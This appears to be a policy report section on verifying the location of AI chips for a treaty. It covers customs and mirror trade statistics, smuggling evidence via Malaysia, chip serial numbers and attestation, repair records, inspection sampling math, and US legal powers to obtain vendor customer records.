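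US exporters must enter an export control number in their filings, which is more precise than the product code they also enter. The numbers 3A090 and 4A090 identify advanced AI chips and computers containing them. But the filings are confidential, and a server shipped directly from Taiwan to Malaysia isn't a US export, so it doesn't need a US filing.

### Filtering by value, weight and route

When customs records identify goods only by product code, an analyst can narrow the search by price. James (2026) reported in *China claims chip exports nearly doubled to $177 billion* that the average chip China exported in the first half of 2026 was worth about a dollar. A shipment of 1,000 chips averaging $25,000 each is therefore very likely to contain AI accelerators.

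This works well for single shipments but badly for monthly totals. If a country imports those 1,000 accelerators and a million one-dollar chips in the same month, the published average is about $26 per chip, which looks like the price of an ordinary processor. Prices also change for reasons not specific to AI accelerators. The value of China's chip exports rose by 96% in that half-year, partly because memory prices rose.

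Value per kilogram helps to separate servers from other computers. A server with eight H100s weighs around 130 kilograms and, if the chips are $25,000 each, costs about $276,000, or roughly $2,100 per kilogram. An $800 notebook that weighs two kilograms comes to $400 per kilogram. The comparison works only within one kind of product, because a phone processor weighs a few grams and can be worth more per kilogram than any server.

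Tracking shipments by route is useful because so much AI hardware starts in Taiwan. In March 2025 Taiwan exported $1.87 billion of computers to Malaysia, 366% more than a year earlier, according to Tom's Hardware's *GPU imports to Malaysia surge by 3,400% in 2025*. The same article gives an increase of 55,117% since March 2023, which is so large mainly because the implied starting value is only $3.4 million. Tom's Hardware's *Massive 366 percent chip shipment surge to Malaysia* notes that Taiwan's trade agency publishes these figures only by four-digit heading. Heading 8471 covers cheap notebooks as well as the most expensive AI servers.

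AI servers are still the most likely explanation for most of the roughly $1.5 billion increase. At the price above, that amount would buy about 5,300 servers containing about 43,000 accelerators. The figures don't show whether the servers stayed in Malaysia, where foreign cloud companies are building data centers, or were soon re-exported.

Some countries' customs records are available shipment by shipment, with the names of the companies and a description of the goods. AEOW/INPACT's *China gets Nvidia GPU for the AI race through Vietnam and Malaysia* (2025) used such records to find six shipments of A100s and H100s to two Chinese companies. The shipments were worth $642,060 in total, enough to buy about 26 H100s at $25,000 each. One trail ran from Nvidia's Singapore branch through Taiwan and Vietnam.

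Customs records reveal only goods that someone described honestly. C4ADS (2026), a nonprofit that investigates illicit networks, counted only chips explicitly mentioned in documents and trade data over six months, and warned that its findings almost certainly understate diversion. Shipment records can also identify a large buyer, such as Megaspeed with its reported $4.6 billion of Nvidia imports, without showing where the hardware is now.

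### Epoch AI's estimate of where the chips went

On October 27, 2026, Epoch AI released AI Chip Imports, a database that estimates how AI chips are distributed among countries. It combines customs records from around the world with data on domestic production, because customs records miss chips that never cross a border, such as Huawei chips made and installed in China. The method relies on Taiwan as the starting point for most of the world's supply, because nearly all advanced AI chips are packaged there, according to a Taiwanese news report by 何 (2026), *美國獨佔全球AI算力逾七成 加速拉大與中國差距*.

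Since 2022, about 72% of AI computing power has ended up in the United States, about 10% in China (including chips that China made itself), and about 18% in all other countries. The American share was higher in the first half of 2026, at 78%.

China's share is larger by number of chips, at about 18%, so the average chip there must have about half the computing power of the average chip elsewhere. 何 attributes this difference to China's reliance on weaker chips and to export controls. If a declaration gave only the number of chips, China's share of the world's holdings would look almost twice as large as it would in H100-equivalents.

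Any estimate of this kind has to avoid counting a chip in every country it passes through. The basic calculation is:

chips that stay in a country = imports + domestic production − exports

If a factory in Mexico receives 100,000 accelerators from Taiwan, builds them into servers and sends 96,000 to the United States, 4,000 remain in Mexico. Counting only imports from Taiwan would assign all 100,000 to Mexico, and adding up every country's imports would count the 96,000 twice.

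Subtracting exports from imports in dollars doesn't work either. At $25,000 each, the 100,000 accelerators enter Mexico as $2.5 billion of parts. If the finished servers cost 38% more than the chips inside them, the 96,000 accelerators that leave are recorded as $3.3 billion of computers. Mexico would seem to have exported $800 million more AI hardware than it imported, so the analyst has to convert both dollar values to chip counts before subtracting.

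Small errors in export estimates matter a lot for countries that assemble servers. If the estimate of Mexico's exports is 5% too low, its remaining stock appears to be 8,800 chips instead of 4,000. The United States' stock is easier to estimate because the country keeps most of what it imports. But if more packaging moves to the United States, some chips will never leave the country and import records will miss them, so Epoch AI's production data will matter more.

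Re-exports, which are goods that arrive and leave again without any processing, cause similar problems, especially in trading centers such as Singapore and Hong Kong. Hong Kong's customs statistics are separate from mainland China's. *WHERE ARE THE CHIPS NOW?* (Crawford, 2026) cites a Reuters report that about 600,000 H200s (the same number of H100-equivalents) were in storage in Hong Kong awaiting shipment to the mainland. These chips would count as Chinese under a definition that includes Hong Kong but would be missing from mainland import records.

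### Why China's share can be 5% or 10%

In April 2026, Epoch AI's ownership data gave Chinese companies just over 5% of the world's AI computing power. Six months later its import data gave China about 10%. Other estimates are different again:

| Estimate | China's share | What it measures |
|---|---|---|
| Pilz and colleagues, March 2025 | 15% | Location of known large AI systems |
| Epoch AI's ownership data, end of 2025 | Just over 5% | Computing power owned by Chinese companies, excluding smuggled chips |
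| Epoch AI's import data, since 2022 | About 10% | Computing power that ended up in China |
| The same import data, by number of chips | About 18% | Chips that ended up in China, whatever their power |

Smuggled chips are probably the largest reason for the gap between 5% and 10%. The ownership figure excludes them, but customs records can include them if the importer declares them on arrival. Chinese companies owned a little over a million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025. Adding Epoch AI's median estimate of 660,000 smuggled H100-equivalents brings the total to about 1.7 million, or 8% of the roughly 20 million worldwide.

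An estimate of China's chip imports can also be higher or lower than an estimate of the chips Chinese companies own. The import estimate leaves out chips that Chinese companies own in Malaysia, for example, and includes chips that foreign companies own in Shanghai. Neither estimate counts the chips that Chinese companies rent from foreign cloud companies abroad.

The import data may also cover chips from Hygon and other Chinese vendors that Epoch AI's sales data leave out.

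Timing seems a less likely explanation. The ownership figure is for the end of 2025, while the import figure also includes the first half of 2026. But the American share of new computing power rose to 78% in those six months, leaving 22% for all other countries, including China, compared with 28% over the whole period. China's share could have risen at the same time only if the other countries' combined share fell by more than the American share rose.

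The import figure is the more relevant of the two for a declaration based on installed location, but it is still very rough. One percentage point of the world total at the end of 2025 was about 200,000 H100-equivalents.

### Comparing two countries' records of the same trade

If Malaysia exports a server to China, the server should appear in both Malaysia's export statistics and China's import statistics. Economists use the term "mirror statistics" for comparing the two. A gap between them can reveal goods that one country failed to record or that a trader described falsely.

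*Trade data consistent with $3B of chips smuggled to China via Malaysia* (Juniewicz, September 17, 2026) applied this method to servers. For 2024 and 2025, China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia, but Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of server exports to China, a difference of $3.2 billion.

Two governments' figures for the same trade almost never match exactly, and most of the reasons are innocent. One is that countries usually include freight and insurance in the value of imports but not of exports. If these costs added 10%, Malaysia's $0.6 billion would become $0.66 billion. The true percentage for servers is probably much lower, since air freight adds only a few thousand dollars to the price of a $276,000 machine.

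Timing can't explain much of the gap either. Goods that left Malaysia in late December 2023 would count as Malaysian exports for 2023 and Chinese imports for 2024. But China's imports averaged about $160 million a month over the two years, so even an extra month of arrivals would explain only 5% of the gap.

The rules for naming countries are a more plausible explanation. Under international guidelines, importing countries record where goods were made, and exporting countries record their last known destination. If a Malaysian factory sold servers to a trader in Hong Kong who resold them in Shanghai, Malaysia would correctly record an export to Hong Kong, and China would correctly record an import from Malaysia. An analyst can test this explanation by checking Hong Kong's statistics for re-exports to China of servers made in Malaysia.

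The same rules complicate the smuggling explanation. A server built in Taiwan that merely passed through Malaysia should appear in China's records as Taiwanese. It would add to the gap only if someone declared Malaysia as its origin, by mistake or to hide where it came from, or if Chinese customs recorded the country it was shipped from instead of its origin.

Free zones are areas where goods can arrive and leave without formally entering the country. If Malaysia's export statistics left out servers that passed through one, China would record imports with no matching Malaysian exports. Legal trade could cause this mismatch, but smugglers also use free zones. Malaysian customs seized 72 servers in the free zone at Kuala Lumpur's airport in June 2026, and another 30 there in October.

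Misclassification can also be innocent. An exporter may regard a machine without its memory or drives as a computer part, while the importer calls it a server. Comparing both countries' totals for all four codes would show whether the missing servers are among Malaysia's recorded exports of parts, but not whether the exporter chose the wrong code honestly. In the June case, the paperwork described the servers as "computer components", according to The Straits Times' *Malaysian Customs seizes AI chips worth $16.7m at Kuala Lumpur airport* (2026). Fortune's *Malaysia intercepted $12.2 million shipment of servers with AI chips* (2026) reports that the October shipment was labeled as electric components.

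Smuggling would explain the direction of the gap well, because it would tend to produce honest import declarations but false or missing export declarations. People who divert restricted chips have to deceive the exporting country and the US government, but the buyer in China has less to hide because Chinese customs doesn't enforce American export controls. Juniewicz's figure of more than $3 billion appears to be the gap itself, which would mean Juniewicz counted almost all of the difference as smuggled chips.

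The gap is consistent with smuggling, but it doesn't show that any particular chip was smuggled. Freight and timing together could explain only a few hundred million dollars of it, but trade through Hong Kong and honest differences in classification could explain much more. Some servers also contain no restricted accelerators. The gap is still good evidence that something is wrong with the records and a strong reason to request the individual declarations.

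The number of chips involved is uncertain even if the whole $3.2 billion gap was smuggling. The 30 servers seized in October were worth about $407,000 each, and the 72 seized in June about $180,000 each. At those prices, $3.2 billion would buy between 7,900 and 18,000 servers, or 63,000 to 143,000 chips at eight accelerators per server. That would be well below Epoch AI's median estimate of all smuggling to China through 2025, unless most of the chips were much more powerful than an H100.

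### What customs data miss

Mirror statistics fail when both records are wrong in the same way. If the exporter and the importer both declare servers as cheap components, or if someone carries chips across the border without declaring them at all, the two countries' records still match. Chinese buyers may now have more reason to hide imports this way. According to Crawford, Beijing has allowed some H200 imports but not large-scale ones, so a company that wants more than its government permits has to hide them from Chinese customs too. The gap with Malaysia could then shrink while smuggling continued or grew.

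The gap could also shrink because Malaysia's records improve. Since July 14, 2025, Malaysia has required exporters of high-performance American AI chips to get a permit and give at least 30 days' notice, according to Bloomberg Government's *Malaysia Controls AI Chip Exports as US Targets China Smuggling* (2025). The rule also covers goods in transit, so legal shipments through a free zone should now leave a record that names the hardware. An inspector could compare those permits with China's import figures. However, Malaysian customs linked the October shipment to a syndicate behind five attempted smuggling operations, so some traders are still avoiding the permit. The two seizures together were worth about $25 million, less than 1% of the gap for 2024 and 2025.

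Statistical offices also often withhold a figure when only one or two companies account for it, because publishing it would reveal those companies' business. This is a particular problem for AI hardware, where a single server maker or cloud company can dominate a route. The goods may still be included in the country's overall total but missing from the line for servers or for a particular trading partner.

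Taiwan matters most for AI chips, but the United Nations trade database doesn't list it by name. Its trade appears under "Other Asia, not elsewhere specified", so an analyst who searches for Taiwan could miss the beginning of almost every route. Taiwan publishes its own statistics, but their format and level of detail differ from the UN's, so matching them with another country's imports takes extra work.

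A treaty could remove some of these obstacles if its members created a separate customs code for accelerators and the servers that contain them, gave inspectors the withheld figures, and had both the sender and the recipient report each transfer. The new code would help track only honestly declared shipments, since a smuggler who now writes "computer components" on the form could keep doing so.

Members would also have to keep their records available. In the Malaysian case, China's import statistics revealed the missing exports. Nothing obliges China to keep publishing them in that much detail. If it stopped, an inspector checking a Chinese declaration would have only Malaysia's figure, which shows $0.6 billion of servers instead of $3.8 billion.

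## Checking individual chips by serial number, warranty and repair records

Customs statistics can show that $3.2 billion of server exports are missing from Malaysia's records, but not which servers those were. To ask a state about a particular chip, an inspector needs records that list chips by serial number and a way to confirm that the chip in the rack is the one the seller recorded.

### What identifies a chip

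An Nvidia accelerator has several identifiers, and only some are visible on the hardware. Nvidia defines most of them in its manual for nvidia-smi, a program that reports the state of a computer's Nvidia GPUs (graphics processing units, the type of chip Nvidia sells as accelerators).

| Identifier | What it identifies | Where an inspector can read it |
|---|---|---|
| Board serial number | The circuit board that holds the GPU | On the board's label and in nvidia-smi |
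| UUID | One GPU | Only in software, since no label carries it |
| PDI, a 64-bit number | One GPU | Only in software |
| Chassis serial number, slot and tray | The server and the GPU's position in it | In nvidia-smi on some systems; the server usually has its own label too |
| Cryptographic key | One GPU | Not readable, but a running GPU can prove that it has the key |

Several GPUs can share one board and therefore one serial number, so a list of 1,000 serial numbers may describe more than 1,000 chips. A declaration would be safer if it gave both the board's serial number and each GPU's UUID. An inspector could then check the label on a chip that is switched off and the UUID on one that is running.

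The GPU also stores the total time its driver has run. If an operator says a chip has trained AI models for two years but the total is three weeks, the chip may be a recent substitute.

An H100's cryptographic key is much harder to copy than a label. Each H100 has its own key pair, and Nvidia certifies the public key. An inspector sends the GPU a random number, and the GPU returns a signed report containing that number, so a report recorded earlier will not pass. Nvidia calls this attestation and describes it as cryptographic proof that a GPU is genuine and runs authentic firmware.

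Nvidia's *GPU Claims* lists the contents of attestation reports, which include the hardware model, a unique device ID, the firmware and driver versions and the certificate's status, but not the chip's location or the board's serial number. Only the oldest version of *GPU Claims* lists the UUID. To match a signed report to a sale, an inspector would need a table linking the device ID to the board.

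A genuine chip can also fail attestation. Nvidia's diagnostics can permanently switch off a faulty memory channel in certain Hopper GPUs. This changes the hardware measurements in the attestation report, and some older drivers then reject them, according to an Nvidia advisory. An inspector should update the driver and repeat the test before calling a chip counterfeit.

### Who can link the numbers

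Nvidia should be able to link each key to a board, since it issues the certificates. For its switch trays, which connect the GPUs in a rack, Nvidia has a separate certificate authority for each factory. If it does the same for its GPUs, a certificate would also identify the factory that made the chip.

The server maker's factory records link boards to servers, and the data center operator's inventory links servers to racks. An inspector with a delivery note for 500 eight-GPU servers needs the factory records to identify the 4,000 GPUs inside.

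Repairs can break these links. Dell's instructions describe how a technician can remove a single H100 from a server. Suppose a GPU in Germany fails, and the technician replaces it with a spare from the Netherlands. The server maker repairs the first GPU and sends it to a customer in Poland. The original sales records now place both GPUs in the wrong country. Germany still has as many GPUs as before, so an inspector there would find the discrepancy only by comparing serial numbers, which would show one GPU missing and another that the records place in the Netherlands.

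Finding the right chip inside a server also takes care, because the same GPU can have different labels. Lenovo's *Install the H100 GPU complex* shows that the GPU in socket 2 appears as slot 24 in the server's management software and as module 2 in nvidia-smi.

Nvidia has more control over repairs to its own DGX servers. It requires a return number for any part sent back from a DGX H100 and allows only replacement parts that it supplies. GPUs are not on the list of parts that customers can replace, so Nvidia's service records should show most GPU swaps in DGX servers. For records of swaps in a Dell or Lenovo server, an inspector would probably have to ask the server maker.

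### Records made after delivery

A chip can reappear in a vendor's records after delivery if its owner registers it for support, reports a fault or connects it to an online service.

| Record | Date | Location |
|---|---|---|
| Warranty registration or support contract | Start and end of coverage | The address the customer gives |
| Return or replacement | The request and each shipment | The addresses for collection and delivery |
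| Driver or firmware download | The download | At most, the internet address of the computer that downloaded the file |
| Attestation check through Nvidia's servers | The check | At most, the internet address of the computer that asked |
| Nvidia's monitoring software | Continuous while it runs | An estimate for each GPU |

Support contracts give honest customers a reason to keep their address up to date. Nvidia asks them to report any move, and needs a correct address to deliver replacements by the next business day. Nvidia's *References and Guidelines* also requires customers to confirm that support is available at the new location. Customers cannot transfer a contract to another company, and Nvidia may end it if the equipment changes hands. A customer who secretly resells the chips can stop using the contract, and the old address will stay on file.

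Many chips have no support contract. According to Nvidia, some purchases include support, but other customers have to buy it from Nvidia, a reseller or a server maker. Contracts also identify a product by serial number only "when applicable". One package Nvidia (2025) offered covered troubleshooting for GPUs from the H100 to the GB300, but included a return service only for networking equipment.

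Returns leave better evidence because someone has to ship a physical part. In *RMA Process*, a 2023 guide to returning faulty GPUs, Nvidia asks customers to attach diagnostic logs. One of these logs includes nvidia-smi data, which by default cover every GPU in the machine. A report about one faulty GPU in an eight-GPU server could therefore also identify the seven working ones.

But GPUs seldom need replacing. Avellar and Grunewald cite a study of 1,056 A100s and H100s at the National Center for Supercomputing Applications, which replaced about 0.45% of them a year. At that rate, a country with 100,000 GPUs would replace about 1,350 over the usual three-year warranty. Even if each failure occurred in a different eight-GPU server and each log covered the whole server, the logs would include about 10,800 GPUs, or 11% of the total. One computing center's failure rate may not apply elsewhere,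 but service records can't substitute for an inventory.

Newer chips may leave even fewer records, because some can repair themselves. According to Nvidia's *RMA Policy*, a Blackwell GPU with repeated errors in one part of its memory can switch to a spare memory channel, if it has one, and keep working.

Driver downloads are weaker evidence, since an operator can copy one file to thousands of machines. Nvidia's monitoring service, Fleet Intelligence, could provide much more. A program on the customer's server sends data about each GPU to a cloud service that Nvidia runs. The service estimates a GPU's location from the delay in communication between the GPU and Nvidia's servers, about as accurately as an IP address would, according to PC Guide's *Nvidia can now track the location of AI GPUs*. That may be accurate enough to identify the country a GPU is in, but not the building.

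Nvidia's location-tracking software is optional, which limits its use against smuggling, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia details new software that enables location tracking for AI GPUs*. Its records would cover customers who have nothing to hide. Avellar and Grunewald rate location checks based on signal delay as highly effective, but note that chips in transit or in storage can't respond to them.

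### Repair shops in China

Vendor service records are least complete for chips imported in violation of export rules. Nvidia cannot legally repair or replace restricted products in China, so their owners go to independent shops. *In China, repair demand for banned Nvidia AI chipsets booms* (BNN Bloomberg, 2025), a Reuters report, covers about a dozen companies that do this work. Two of them, in Shenzhen, said they mostly repair H100s, which the United States banned from sale to China before Nvidia launched them.

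One shop repairs up to 500 Nvidia AI chips a month and charges 10,000 to 20,000 yuan ($1,400 to $2,800) for each. It tests repaired chips under data center conditions in a room that can hold 256 servers. The other can repair up to 200 a month and charges about 10% of a chip's original price. The work includes diagnosing memory faults and replacing broken parts.

Nvidia may have no record of a repaired chip after its first sale, or may still list it under a buyer in another country. An inspector who concluded that China had few restricted chips because no service requests came from there would be badly wrong.

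The repair figures are a poor basis for estimating how many restricted chips are in China, because the result depends heavily on the assumed failure rate. At full capacity, the two shops could repair 8,400 chips a year. Industry sources told Reuters that a GPU generally lasts two to five years before it needs a repair, so 8,400 repairs a year would imply between 16,800 and 42,000 GPUs in use. The 0.45% replacement rate would instead imply almost 1.9 million, nearly three times Epoch AI's median estimate for all smuggled chips in H100-equivalents.

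The two rates measure different things, since a shop also repairs faults that don't require a new chip, and many of the GPUs in China have run around the clock for years. The shops' capacity is not the same as their output, and some of the chips they repair are legal because Nvidia sold the A100 for more than two years before the ban.

The repair business is therefore good evidence that working restricted chips are in China, but poor evidence of how many. The shops' job records could be more useful to an inspector, especially if they include serial numbers. Each record with a serial number would show that a specific chip was in Shenzhen on a particular date, and Nvidia or the server maker could look up the chip's first buyer.

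### Three ways to check a chip

Avellar and Grunewald compare methods for checking that exported chips have stayed where they should be. They rate a method high if it would be hard to evade for well-resourced state-linked organizations, companies that buy through shell companies, and brokers who exist mainly to divert chips. They rate it low if a moderately resourced adversary could defeat it alone. They based the ratings on their own judgment, not on tests.

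**Shipping papers (low).** An auditor picks a random sample of chips and compares the export license, purchase order, invoice and end-use statement for each. The auditor then uses the carrier's tracking data, the air waybill or bill of lading, and the warehouse's receiving log to check that the goods moved as described. Forgers can defeat this check, and it covers events only up to delivery, so it would not reveal that a chip left the warehouse a month later.

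**On-site serial checks (high).** The data center operator sends its inventory, rack map and delivery records in advance. Inspectors then visit, compare the serial numbers of a random sample of chips with the records, and check that the equipment works. People can fake labels, as prosecutors allege in the Supermicro case, so Avellar and Grunewald suggest using serial numbers as a first screen and attestation of a running chip as confirmation.

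On-site checks are effective because it is hard to show inspectors a working chip with the right identity when that chip is in another country. But they are expensive and intrusive, so Avellar and Grunewald would reserve them for high-risk exports. To look for a particular chip, inspectors need sales and shipping records showing that it should be there. Without them, they could still notice that a building was too small for the number of chips supposedly inside.

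**Random return requests (high)**

An authority picks serial numbers at random from a central registry and asks the owners to send in those chips within a set time, such as 24 to 48 hours. Avellar and Grunewald suggest sending them to a nearby US embassy, consulate or commercial office by a well-known carrier such as FedEx. Staff there verify each chip and return it. If a chip is late, missing or tampered with, the authority investigates or inspects the site.

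The short deadline gives an owner little time to bring a chip back from another country. Inspectors don't have to travel, and data centers already have procedures for removing faulty GPUs. The authority could also lend the owner a replacement from a reserve stock. The main cost would be storage and trained staff at each office, so Avellar and Grunewald suggest starting in a few places with a high risk of diversion, such as Singapore, Thailand and Malaysia.

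Treaty inspectors could use the same method with an international office instead of an embassy. But meeting a return request shows only that the owner could get hold of the chip quickly. A state could return a chip from a secret data center as easily as one from a declared site.

### Which list to draw from

Inspectors can take serial numbers for on-site checks and return requests from either the state's declaration or the vendor's records. Checking numbers from the declaration shows whether it is correct, and checking numbers from the vendor's records shows whether the declaration is complete. According to Baker, nuclear inspections that focused on declared facilities repeatedly missed undeclared ones.

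If an inspector has both lists in digital form, a computer can compare every serial number in seconds, so the inspector doesn't need a sample at this stage. Sampling becomes useful when each comparison takes work or reveals something sensitive. Chips sold through a distributor and two resellers may take days to trace to a country, and a vendor may agree to disclose 300 customer records but not three million.

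A state could declare every serial number on the vendor's list but give a false address for chips that it keeps at a secret site. The declaration would still match the vendor's list. To detect this, inspectors would also have to pick a sample of chips from the declaration and look for them at the declared addresses.

### How many chips to check

The earlier example of 60 chips assumed that the declaration omitted one in twenty. If it omits a share *m* of the chips on the vendor's list, *n* random draws all find declared chips with probability (1 − *m*)ⁿ. For a 95% chance of finding at least one missing chip, this must be no more than 5%:

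(1 − *m*)ⁿ ≤ 0.05, so *n* ≥ ln 0.05 ÷ ln(1 − *m*)

If 1% of the chips are missing, *n* is 299. If 5% are missing, it is 59.

| Share of chips missing | Sample for a 95% chance | Sample for a 99% chance |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 29 | 44 |
| 5% | 59 | 90 |
| 1% | 299 | 459 |
| 0.1% | 2,995 | 4,603 |

When a small share of the listed chips is missing, the random sample needed for a 95% chance of including at least one missing chip is about three divided by that share. The length of the list hardly matters. With 1% missing, an inspector would need to check about 294 chips from a list of 10,000 and 299 from a list of a million.

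A hidden cluster of fixed size is harder to find in a country with many chips because it makes up a smaller share of the list. Scher and Thiergart think a state could hide a cluster of 5,000 chips. That would be 5% of a list of 100,000, so 59 checks would probably be enough to find it. On a list of a million, it would be 0.5% and require 598 checks. On a list of 10 million, it would be 0.05% and require almost 6,000.

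Finding no missing chips in a sample doesn't prove that the declaration is complete. After 299 successful checks, the inspector can be 95% confident that less than 1% of the chips on the list are missing from the declaration. If the list has a million chips, nearly 10,000 could still be undeclared.

Some chips will also be missing for innocent reasons. If owners replace 0.45% of their GPUs each year and the chips on the list are two years old, a sample of 299 would contain, on average, two or three that have already gone back to the vendor. The chance of drawing at least one is about 93%, so an inspector who treated any missing chip as a violation would accuse almost every honest state. Return records are most useful in these cases, because if they show that the vendor received the faulty chip and sent a replacement, the inspector can check the replacement's serial number instead.

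### When missing chips are in the same place

The formula assumes that every chip on the list is equally likely to be selected and that the draws are independent. The inspector must pick the serial numbers in a way the state cannot predict. The inspector must also be able to find out whether each selected chip is declared, because dropping the difficult cases could exclude the very chips that someone has hidden.

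Checking many chips at each of a few sites reduces inspectors' travel, but it works badly if the missing chips are concentrated in a few places. That is likely, since a state would more plausibly hide a whole data center than one chip in every rack.

Suppose the vendor delivered 100,000 chips to 100 addresses, 1,000 to each, and the state left all the chips at five of those addresses off its declaration. An inspector who draws 60 serial numbers at random from the whole list has a 95% chance of picking at least one undeclared chip. If the inspector instead picks three addresses at random and checks 20 chips at each, the chance falls to about 14%. The state declared either all the chips at an address or none of them, so checking 20 chips at each of the three addresses is no more likely to reveal an omission than checking one at each.

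The inspector would have to visit 45 addresses to get back to 95%. Drawing 60 serial numbers from the whole list would require about as much travel, because those chips would be spread over an average of about 45 addresses.

Return requests avoid this problem because the chips are sent to the authority, so inspectors do not have to travel. The authority can sample from the whole list, and receiving 60 chips from 45 addresses costs it little more than receiving 60 from three. Where inspectors have to visit, they could first compare the delivery addresses in the server makers' records with the sites in the declaration. An address that received 1,000 chips but is missing from the declaration would be the obvious place to start.

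## Whether chipmakers can be made to show inspectors their customer records

Inspectors can draw serial numbers at random from a vendor's list only if the vendor hands over the list, and companies closely guard their customers' names. To get the list, inspectors would need a government that can compel its vendors to disclose it, a law that lets that government share what it receives, and some way to get records from sellers and buyers in other countries. The United States matters most because Nvidia, AMD, Google, Amazon, Dell and Supermicro are all American.

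### What the US government can already demand

The US Export Administration Regulations require companies to keep records of each export for five years. These include contracts, invoices, correspondence and financial records (section 762.2). Companies must produce them when BIS or another US agency asks (section 762.7), and section 758.7 lets BIS's enforcement officers check shipments and their documents. Avellar and Grunewald confirm that BIS may trace sales and shipping records, but find it unclear how systematically it does so. BIS has a small budget and outdated technology. The Trump administration has requested $450 million for it for fiscal year 2027, which they think would not fully close the gap.

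Export law doesn't cover domestic sales, such as one from Nvidia to a data center in Texas. Most AI computing power ends up in the United States, so export files would be of little use for checking the US declaration, which would be the largest.

The Defense Production Act can fill much of that gap. Section 705 lets the government require reports and inspect company books for information it needs for national defense, and the Commerce Department uses it to run mandatory surveys of whole industries. Willful refusal is a crime punishable by a fine of up to $10,000 or up to a year in prison. Nvidia took in about $10,000 in revenue every second in the quarter to April 2026, so the prison term is the only serious deterrent.

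President Biden used this act in October 2023 to order the owners of very large computing clusters to report the clusters' location and total computing power. The initial threshold, equal to roughly 50,000 H100s, was far too high for a treaty. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025. Section 705 also expires unless Congress renews it, so a treaty that relied on it alone could lose its source of data.

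### The license rule of November 2026

The Bureau of Industry and Security's (BIS) *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), in force since November 19, requires a license to send advanced AI chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, where BIS sees a higher-than-normal risk of diversion. License applications identify the parties to a sale, the goods and the quantity, which gives BIS a much fuller view of chip sales to these countries.

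The requirement also covers transfers within those countries, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's analysis, *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). A distributor in Malaysia that resells servers to another Malaysian company may therefore need its own license. That would extend the government's records beyond the first sale, where Nvidia's records usually end.

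Companies headquartered in the United States are exempt if the transactions are reported. *US curbs China's remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres* (Stan, 2026) describes the reports as monthly, and Morrison Foerster notes that whoever exports, re-exports or transfers the chips must file them. If the reports give quantities and destinations, BIS can calculate how many chips Microsoft or Oracle received in Malaysia, which no public source shows.

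The rule also covers renting. In 2009 BIS took the position that providing computing power over the internet was not subject to export rules, and reaffirmed this in 2014, according to *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026), by the law firm Wiley. Under that position, a Chinese company could rent American chips in Malaysia without anyone applying for a license for the service.

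Suppliers now need a license if they know that a data center, anywhere in the world, will provide significant computing power to companies headquartered in China, Macau or other listed countries. The threshold is 12 million units of total processing performance, a measure that multiplies a chip's speed by the bit length of its operations. An H100 has about 15,800 units, so the threshold is about 760 H100s. Data centers that already served such customers have 90 days, until mid-February 2027, to get a license. Data centers that start serving them later also need one, so the license files should show some changes of use that happen long after a chip's first sale.

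These records still have gaps. A license doesn't prove delivery. The license requirement for rented computing power depends on "knowledge", so a supplier deceived about the final user may never apply for a license, although the rule requires robust checks on customers and their owners. Chips shipped directly from Taiwan to Germany would normally need neither a US license nor a US export filing.

The government can also change the rule, which is interim and open for comment until January 19, 2027. The rule formally rescinds the AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025, which would have required licenses worldwide but was never enforced. If the government dropped the requirement for Malaysia, the new records would stop.

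### Other files in Washington

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) obtains more detail when it gives a company something in return. Its *Expansion of Validated End User Authorization* (2024) lets approved foreign data centers receive advanced chips without a separate license for each shipment, provided they keep the inventories and send the half-yearly reports mentioned earlier. The host country must also assure the US government that the technology will be "safe and secure", according to Export Compliance Daily (2024). A treaty could similarly require an up-to-date inventory as a condition of access to new chips.

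One rule for sales to China should also produce a record of domestic sales. *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026), from the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), limits an exporter's licensed sales of H200-class chips to China to 50% of the volume it sells in the United States. To show that it is below the cap, the exporter has to count its US sales of the same product. This count gives BIS a domestic sales total that it could not get from export filings alone, but does not show where any chip is located.

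Requiring reports after shipment has an older precedent. Bureau of Industry and Security rules require exporters of certain high-performance computers to file reports after shipping to some countries and to keep the related records.

| Record | Who supplies it | What it could show | Main gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Export filing | The exporter or its agent | Goods, value, recipient and destination | Shipments that begin outside the US |
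| License file | The exporter or reseller | The parties and the permitted quantity | Sales that need no license; actual deliveries |
| Report under the November 2026 rule | The exporter or reseller | Transactions for US-headquartered companies in five countries | Earlier shipments |
| Half-yearly data center report | An approved foreign operator | Chips held at a site | Operators outside the program |
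| Defense Production Act survey | Any company under US jurisdiction | Sales of any kind, including domestic ones | A snapshot, unless Commerce repeats it |

The Chip Security Act, introduced in both houses of Congress in May 2025, would go further by requiring advanced chips to have a location-checking mechanism before export. As introduced, it would also let the Commerce Department keep a record of each exported chip's location and current user, and make license holders report credible information that a chip had been diverted. This record would be close to the registry that a treaty needs, but it would leave out chips that stay in the United States because the bill covers only exports.

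### Sharing the records with foreign inspectors

US law limits the government's freedom to share the records it has. The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 bars public release of license applications and related information unless the commerce secretary decides that release is in the national interest. Defense Production Act surveys have similar protection, and an official who discloses confidential answers without authority can go to prison. The Trade Secrets Act also makes it a crime for federal employees to reveal confidential business information unless another law authorizes it.

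The rules for export filings are stricter, and forbid even the exporter from giving a copy of its own filing to a foreign government for any purpose. Nvidia could show a foreign inspector the invoice for a shipment, if its contracts allowed, but not the export form it filed with the US government. The commerce secretary can, however, authorize disclosure in the national interest and limit who sees the information.

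These exceptions probably allow a willing administration to start sharing records without a new law. But a foreign government would have little reason to trust an arrangement that the next commerce secretary could cancel, and American companies might challenge it in court. A statute naming the records and the international body entitled to see them would be a much firmer basis for sharing.

The Constitution also limits what such a statute could do. In *City of Los Angeles v. Patel* (2015), the Supreme Court struck down an ordinance that required hotels to show police their guest registers on demand, because hotel owners could not have a neutral decision-maker review the demand before they complied. A chipmaker's customer list is a similar business record. A statute implementing a treaty could meet the objection by using subpoenas that companies can contest before complying, though each contested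 subpoena would delay the inspectors.

### The 2021 request for customer data

The US government has already asked foreign chipmakers for customer information. In September 2021, during a worldwide chip shortage, the Commerce Department published a questionnaire for companies that make and buy semiconductors, with answers due November 8. The department asked producers for their inventories, order backlogs and delivery times and, for each product, the three largest customers and each one's share of sales. Answering was voluntary, but Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo warned that the department could use compulsory measures if companies did not cooperate.

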